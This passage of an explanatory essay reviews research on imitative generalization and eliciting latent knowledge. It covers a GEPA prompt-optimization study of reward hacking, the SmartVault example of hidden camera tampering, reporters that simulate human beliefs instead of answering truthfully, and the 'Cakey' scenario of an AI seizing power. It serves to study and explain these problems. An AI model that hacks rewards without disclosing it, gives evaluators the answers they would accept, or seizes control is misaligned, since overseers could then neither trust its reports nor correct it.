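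When a GEPA prompt led to frequent hacking, it described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. In all three environments, RL-trained models that hacked about as often mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. One prompt for the second environment instructed the model to check whether the user consults professionals or follows advice without review, then debunk the belief in the first case and confirm it in the second. The RL-trained models very rarely mentioned sorting users this way. The comparison favours prompts somewhat, because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing.

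They then had a language model delete the passages describing the exploit. The training reward generally fell, but hacking decreased and performance on the real task improved. Some of the remaining text looked harmless but still affected the model. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. A person can therefore read an entire prompt without foreseeing how a language model will respond to it.

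In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as RL did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, as Barnes feared. But GEPA also makes a few large changes where RL makes many small ones. Showing the second language model sample answers from an RL-trained model, even without the reasoning behind them, closed part of the gap. Better prompts therefore existed, and at least some of the shortfall came from GEPA's failure to find them. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) reports a worse failure of GEPA's search. Starting from a defective prompt, GEPA reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.81% to 13.50%. A method that tested hypotheses about what was going wrong, and sometimes restarted at random, reached 87.57% from the same prompt.

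The experiment differs from imitative generalization in several ways. A language model uses the instructions in place of a person, and a reward function replaces the labelled answers. A prompt's plausibility is judged only once, when passages are deleted after the search has settled on its strategy. Under Barnes's objective, implausible instructions would lose points throughout the search, which would steer it towards better ones.

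One of the experiment's limitations might also apply to the scheme. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism even before any optimization, so a prompt didn't need to tell it to. The researchers had to demand criticism more forcefully before they could study the hack. Similarly, if people already make a mistake on their own, z wouldn't need to contain it, so reading z wouldn't reveal it.

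In June 2026 a commenter on the post noted "big similarities" to imitative generalization and said they knew of no empirical work on the scheme itself. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, come closer to its objective, though they present their work as prompt optimization. They score a prompt by how well it explains labelled examples, plus a prior. They also partly get around the lack of a gradient, because the reader is a neural network and its gradients can suggest which words to change. The same should be possible with M_L. Starting from prompts found by an earlier method, they raised average accuracy on 24 tasks from 60.04% to 63.23%.

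Their prior comes from a language model and favours fluent text, which helps keep instructions readable. But "a husky is a dog in a picture with a white lower half" is about as fluent as "a husky is a large dog that looks like a wolf". Choosing between them would require a prior trained on people's judgments of which rule is more likely to be true.

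## Does it solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

In the husky example, people can use z* because it is about huskies. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, argue that z* could instead predict the data well but never mention the things people want to ask about, and that imitative generalization would then fail even if everything else about it worked. Their report, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is about how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that people can't check. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

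### The SmartVault

The report's main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery using a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted video people would approve of.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted video looks fine in both cases. But the predictor had to account for the swap or the tampering to predict that video, so the information must be somewhere in its computation.

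To extract the predictor's knowledge, developers add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens, including clumsy tampering. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

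Christiano and colleagues test this hope by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend directly on which others and probabilities describing each dependence. A node can be broad, such as whether the diamond is in the room, or narrow, such as the voltage on one wire. Real models are messier, but the authors think a good training method shouldn't fail on a model this simple.

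Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into human ones. Suppose the predictor has a node for each point in space, representing what is there, while people have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and checks which human value applies, so if the diamond has been stolen, it reports the theft whatever the camera shows.

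The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. If the tampering would fool a person, it answers that the diamond is safe.

As with Barnes's truthful and human-like models, both reporters get a perfect score on the easy cases if the labels are right, but the human simulator scores higher if some labels are mistaken.

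"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines possible remedies through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a world in which it would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the right information. That world has to be possible but needn't be likely. The report uses this worst-case standard because a method that works for human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The method must also take only a little more computation than training the predictor alone.

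### From better labels to a better Bayes net

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the videos. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer would disagree with the operator's label and lose points.

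The breaker replies with a reporter that does inference as thoroughly as it can within the human Bayes net. This reporter checks all hundred weaknesses, so its answers match the operator's labels. It still misses an attack that depends on physics people don't know, such as an unfamiliar property of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory.

The builder can then try to extend what people know by using AI assistants, trained by amplification or debate, to help them do science faster. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this is safe. The breaker answers that gradient descent may learn some things with less compute than any process resembling science. For example, training a successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute than training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. With limited compute,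 the assistants would leave people without some of the knowledge that the predictor has learned.

The builder next proposes imitative generalization because it lets people benefit from gradient descent themselves. Each candidate z is a change that people could make to their Bayes net. M_L predicts what a person with AI assistants would predict after adopting the change. The search looks for the change that gives the best predictions of the video, while M_prior penalizes changes that people find improbable.

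A person who has adopted the best change operates the vault and labels the videos. This answers the breaker's last point, because the search should find the best net that the budget allows, even if reaching it through science would have taken far more resources. A reporter that simulates people who have only scientific knowledge would get some of the new labels wrong.

### A world model without diamonds

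In Barnes's dog example, the questions in both D and D′ are about breeds. In the SmartVault, the search scores people on how well they predict video, but they care about questions about the diamond, so the best-scoring net need not have a node for diamonds.

The breaker therefore supposes that it has none. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the model's concepts don't match human ones. People who adopted such a net could predict the video very well and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. The net could also keep the old nodes but change their meaning, so that a node labelled "diamond" might come to mean that the camera shows a diamond. The authors consider this just as bad, and worse if nobody notices.

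A toy world from the report's appendix, a grid of cells that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, helps show the problem. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid. They explain these counts with objects, such as one that moves diagonally and another that flickers.

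If imitative generalization gave them Conway's rules and a good estimate of the starting cells, they could predict the counts better than before. But to say whether a diagonal mover was in a certain block, they would also need to know which pattern of cells makes up a diagonal mover, and there was no reason for the search to include that.

The human prior does little to help here. It penalizes ideas that people find far-fetched, such as the white-pixel rule for huskies, but Conway's rules are simple and true. People might find them very plausible and still be unable to use them.

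### How strong is the counterexample?

The counterexample shows that imitative generalization doesn't guarantee usable knowledge, but not that the problem will occur. Christiano and colleagues find it useful to give examples in which people reason about solid objects and an AI reasons about atoms, but they think such a clean split is not very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches that people would struggle to describe. They also think large language models might mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't yet found inside them.

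The authors regard imitative generalization as more speculative than debate or amplification, and more likely to run into serious difficulties, but for this test they assume that all the narrower technical problems can be solved. A faster search or a more readable format for z therefore wouldn't answer the objection unless it also preserved the concepts people need.

Using gradient descent only for narrow subjects might preserve them. People could learn a new model of transistors, for example, and keep their ordinary understanding of diamonds and robbers. The authors mention this hope but set it aside because they want a method that works even if broad, incomprehensible models turn out to be the most useful.

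They also argue that people might be able to understand a strange net once they had it. They compare this to being given the code of a simulation we live in, along with the program that turns it into video. Discovering the code might take civilization tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it correspond to everyday things might take perhaps only a few years, because the right correspondence might "click into place".

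The authors had no general answer to how people would recognize that correspondence in any net they might receive. Training a reporter to find it may produce a human simulator again. This part of ELK, matching a model's concepts to human ones, is called ontology identification. The authors were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists.

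### How Christiano reached the problem

The ELK report presents imitative generalization as a proposal that fails, but Christiano came to ontology identification through it. He began with the danger that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with goals of its own. Imitative generalization offered a way to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent. The most obvious difficulty was then ontology mismatch. If the agent's goal is simple in its own terms, people who share its model of the world may still be unable to tell whether its plans are dangerous.

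In his 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he contrasts an "intended policy", which translates the model's beliefs into language, with one that predicts what people would say. These were later called the direct translator and the human simulator in work on eliciting latent knowledge.

Shortly before writing that post, Christiano had looked for a training method that would favour honest answers. A model that already predicts human behaviour needs little more to predict human answers, but to answer honestly it needs a whole scheme for translating its concepts into language. He thought imitative generalization might remove this disadvantage. A network would learn only the model of the world, and people would judge which translations were plausible. This resembles Barnes's network with notes, where the notes serve as the translation.

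He put that idea aside to see whether a single network could learn both parts. In his illustration, a world model takes N bits to specify, the part that predicts human answers takes 1,000 more, and the part that answers honestly takes 10,000 more. Without intervention, training would favor the part that predicts human answers because it takes fewer bits to specify.

His remedy was to specify both parts and half of the world model first, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. The facts about human behaviour belong to the other half. Developers would fill in that half on the condition that both parts give the same answers on a set of trusted questions. Few possible descriptions of human behaviour meet this condition, so it could save about 10,000 bits:

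(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

This only removes the disadvantage. To give honest answers an advantage, he proposed adding harder questions on which a simple labelling process goes wrong but a more careful one doesn't. Evan Hubinger worked with him on the proposal and described many problems with it, along with ways to fix some of them, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

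Another of Christiano's 2021 posts, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, describes a case that this method didn't seem to handle. Let S be the set of possible histories of the world in human terms, and S′ the set in the AI's terms. Given an observation ω, such as a video, a person infers a distribution over the histories in S that would have produced it, and answers from that. The AI infers a distribution over S′ instead. To answer honestly, it needs a translation c from S′ to S:

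HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Here q is the question, P and P′ are the human's and the AI's beliefs about which histories are likely, and O and O′ give the observation that each history would produce. A model can produce the human answer without c, which may be very complicated, so predicting human answers could be simpler than answering honestly, even if the AI had no other reason to model people.

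Suppose that in one history there is a cat in the room, and in another there is no cat but a hacked camera shows one. The intended translation describes the two histories differently. If the AI instead generates the video and predicts what a person would infer from it, it translates both histories as "there is a cat in the room".

The translation also leaves things out. If people have no concept of bacteria, c omits bacteria, and an infection looks like bad luck. Christiano had expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable, because events that people can't understand do harm only through consequences they can understand. He was more worried about corrupted observations.

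One of his suggestions returns to imitative generalization. Since c leads to concepts people understand, it might be possible to write all or part of c in a form they can read, then search for it using the human prior. He didn't see how to turn this into an algorithm. If c is as complicated as he feared, the notes in Barnes's version might also have to be very long. Christiano and colleagues add that when the translation is more complex than the predictor itself, a reporter can easily make up the structure its evaluators hope to find.

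### What the ELK report still uses it for

ARC's broader plan for safe AI includes imitative generalization. The report describes an imaginary system called Cakey, which is rewarded in training for baking delicious cakes. Once it is capable enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, developers would use imitative generalization and amplification to find instructions that let people bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be little more than "run this physics simulation", so developers would need a solution to ELK to connect the simulation to things people care about, such as whether anyone is alive. People could then judge possible futures, and developers could train a safer system on their judgments.

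In this plan, ELK makes the knowledge from imitative generalization usable. The authors thought much of the difficulty was in the ELK step.

They also consider predictors that do some learning of their own. For example, a predictor might train a small model of the objects in a particular room before predicting how they will move. That inner model could contain knowledge that the main reporter misses. The reporter might train an inner reporter to extract it, but could train another human simulator instead.

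Imitative generalization might instead identify the inner learning process and show it to people, who could then apply an ELK method to it directly. It might also help with a predictor that uses an inner model to plan. The inner model may be simpler to learn on its own, in a form people can use, because a description of the whole predictor has to include it. The authors had "very little idea" how hard ELK would be in such cases.

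Another appendix combines imitative generalization with regularization, which penalizes undesirable features of a model during training. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because a human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the direct translator may keep getting larger. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, although the appendix describes it as more promising.

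They hoped to improve such penalties until even a bad reporter had to use direct translation for part of its work, along with some misleading shortcuts. In one example, a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to take the diamond. At that point nobody can say whether the diamond will be stolen, but it's already certain that people will believe it is safe. A reporter that saves time by stopping there will answer "safe".

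Developers could then ask people with AI assistants to play the same training game, and use imitative generalization to find whatever information helps them score well. If the penalties worked, that information would include the direct translation as well as the shortcuts. When people wanted true answers, they could use the translation and ignore the shortcuts.

The authors thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties this far. That estimate doesn't cover the plan's other requirements, which are that imitative generalization find useful strategies at least as well as ordinary training does and present them in a form people could use. In their advice for a developer facing ELK in practice, the authors called combining imitative generalization with several of these penalties particularly promising, but they were unsure whether anyone could get it to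 work.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) puts the problem into mathematical form. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when making it. Variables that the developers can't observe can't directly affect the reward. For example, developers who have records of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine can't check an answer about sunshine against the facts.

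They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. Their positive result covers questions that the agent's observations can settle. In almost all environments of a suitable kind, a sufficiently capable agent's honest answers to such questions are also truthful. Developers who can reliably reward truthful answers therefore reward honesty as well.

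The negative results concern evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn these mistakes, every agent that maximizes the training reward will copy them. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a broader term than "human simulator".

Their main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. An agent that matches the evaluator (an evaluation simulator) then earns the same reward in training as one that gives the most probable answer, and their answers differ only later. If the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

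The abstract states more broadly that no method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, but the proof depends on the assumption of indifference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a method that favours honest agents for some other reason, as ARC hoped its penalties would. It also shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is.

Imitative generalization is unusual because its final model is supposed to be an evaluation simulator, imitating the answers people give with z*. If z* lets people answer the questions in D′ correctly, imitating those answers does no harm. If z* leads people to make consistent mistakes, the model will learn them.

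We can't tell from the theorem which of these will happen, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. They leave ontology mismatch to future work. Their proof therefore neither strengthens nor weakens ARC's counterexample, in which people receive an excellent model of the world but can't find the diamond in it.
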